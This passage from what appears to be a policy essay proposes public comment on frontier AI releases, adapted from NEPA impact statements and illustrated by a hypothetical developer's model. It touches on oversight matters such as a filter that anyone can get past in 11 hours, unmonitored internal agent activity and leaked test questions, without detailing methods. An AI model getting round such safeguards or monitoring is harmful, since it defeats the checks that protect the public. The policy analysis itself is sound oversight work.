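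These periods are no longer a general legal minimum. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirms that the department will take comment on drafts only when it thinks that would help. The department says its bureaus have regularly taken such comment since 2025, but all the examples it lists are environmental assessments, not full impact statements.

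Comment takes up little of a NEPA review. The Interior Department says statements took an average of 4.1 years to complete between 2010 and 2024, and a 45-day comment period is about 3% of that. Even the paid fast track gives an agency a year from the notice of intent, according to JD Supra's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures*. For Larkfield, comment takes up 45 of the 70 days, because the company had finished most of its tests before publishing the draft. AI developers would therefore notice a 45-day wait much more than highway builders do.

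They would also lose more by waiting. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for almost a year. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the top spot, and the median lead was about seven weeks. Only three led for more than 70 days, and all three reached the top in 2024. A company that finished a leading model and then waited 70 days would probably lose the lead before anyone could buy the model.

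The median somewhat overstates the pressure. Epoch counts any increase as a new leader, even one within the margin of error, which many customers wouldn't notice. The index also combines all companies, whereas the procedure would apply to each developer separately. But individual companies also release models quickly. By Epoch's dates, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7 after 70 days, Opus 4.8 after another 42, and Claude Fable 5 after another 12. Under Larkfield's timetable, the public would have had to comment on the last two at almost the same time.

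### Comment on a family, on the framework, or after release

Environmental law already lets agencies review related projects together. An agency can write a programmatic statement for the whole group and then "tier" later reviews to it, referring back to the earlier analysis instead of repeating it. Under the Interior Department's procedures, a later project needs only a shorter assessment if the programmatic statement has already analysed its significant effects.

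Larkfield could do the same for all models it trains with similar methods and runs on its own servers. The public would comment once on the types of training data, the computing range and the monitoring. Each release would then need comment only on what had changed. In the example, only two of the five items would remain in the 70 days, the novice trial and the safeguard weakness.

A family's statement can become outdated as its models improve, though. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4 scored 143 in May 2025 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 a year later. That gain is about as large as the gap between Opus 4 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 129. The limits of a family should therefore depend on results in dangerous-capability tests, and a model that exceeded those limits would need its own full statement.

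The public could comment on the safety framework months before a model exists. They could argue about the thresholds, the tests and who may read what, without delaying any release. Early comment would have helped with the novice trial, because the statistician could have worked out from the plan alone that 40 people per group was too few. Under Navaie's code, researchers should register their analysis plans in advance, and a framework could include those plans. If Larkfield had published its plan, it could have recruited more people or chosen a different test.

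Nobody could have used the framework to find the failed repair or the leaked test questions. The company could also change the framework after taking comments, so a material change should reopen comment on the part that changed. No frontier developer appears to run a formal comment period on its framework that requires it to reply to comments.

The third remedy is to release first and take comments afterwards. Agencies do something similar with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The Interior Department changed its NEPA rules this way in 2025. Releasing first does not delay the developer. Larkfield could change its filter within hours if a commenter found a flaw, since it hosts the model itself. But in the example, the objections to the novice trial and the filter would arrive after release, when anyone with 11 hours could get past the filter. By then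 Larkfield would have paying customers and a reason to defend its original decision.

A duty to revise the impact statement would also need clear wording. The Interior Department must supplement a statement only while a major federal action "remains to occur". Under a similar rule, an AI company could argue that its action ended on the day it released the model. To prevent this, the law would have to treat each day the company offers the model as part of the action. It would also have to set a deadline for changing the safeguards as well as the statement. Even then, it would do little about published weights.

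None of the three would be enough on its own for Larkfield-3, but they could be combined. The public would comment in advance on the framework and the model family. Before release, it would have 21 days to comment on the novice trial, the safeguard weakness and anything outside the family's limits, and Larkfield would have another 14 days to answer and decide. Less urgent points could wait until after release, with a duty to revise. The wait would fall from 70 days to 35, which is two weeks less than the median lead on Epoch's index. But cleared readers would have to prepare their confidential comments in three weeks, which is realistic only if they have already read the family's confidential annex.

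### Delay, small developers and too few reviewers

Even a 35-day wait could backfire if rivals abroad don't have to wait. The public might then face a similar model from a company that took no comments, while the careful company lost customers. This risk depends on how many leading developers the law covers, and it would be greater under a single US state's law than under an international agreement.

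Delaying a release also doesn't delay internal use. Larkfield's agents would keep working during all 70 days, and the unmonitored 22% is a risk from the first day. Public comment on monitoring should therefore not wait for a release. It could follow the quarterly public reports that Charnock and colleagues recommend. They also want the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and the same document could respond to the public's comments.

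Small companies can't easily spare staff to host evaluators and answer hundreds of comments. The simplest relief is to exempt them, for instance with a threshold for computing power, but Epoch's figures suggest that such a threshold could exempt some very capable models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 that California uses to define a frontier developer. The model scores 149.7 on Epoch's index, which measures general capability rather than danger. That score is level with GPT-5, which led the index in August 2025.

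It would be better to scale the work to what the model can do and what the developer claims. Navaie's code partly does this for research. Exploratory work only has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while claims that justify releasing a model have to meet the full standard. Similarly, a small company whose model scores low on the basic tests for dangerous capabilities could file only a few pages. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison to reduce the burden of hosting evaluators.

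Larger companies could also pay more. Under a 2025 law, sponsors of NEPA projects can halve the review deadlines by paying 125% of the expected cost of preparing or overseeing the documents, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* (2025). A regulator could charge large AI developers a similar fee without promising them a faster review, and spend part of it on reviewers for small companies.

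More money wouldn't immediately produce enough reviewers. The Larkfield review needs seven people for about a month: two external reviewers, an embedded evaluator and four cleared readers. Model releases also cluster. By Epoch's dates, six developers (Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek) released new models between April 16 and April 24, 2026. Reviewing them all the way Larkfield is reviewed would have taken 42 people at once, and the six companies would probably have wanted the same few virologists.

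Embedded evaluators who stay at a company would help, because they wouldn't have to relearn its systems for each release. Navaie's code also includes verification by lottery. After developers had filed, a regulator could randomly choose which items get a full external review, so companies couldn't know in advance which claims would be checked. Nobody has tried this for AI impact statements. A company might still submit a weak analysis if the chance of review were low, so tests of whether a model can help with weapons should always get a reviewer.
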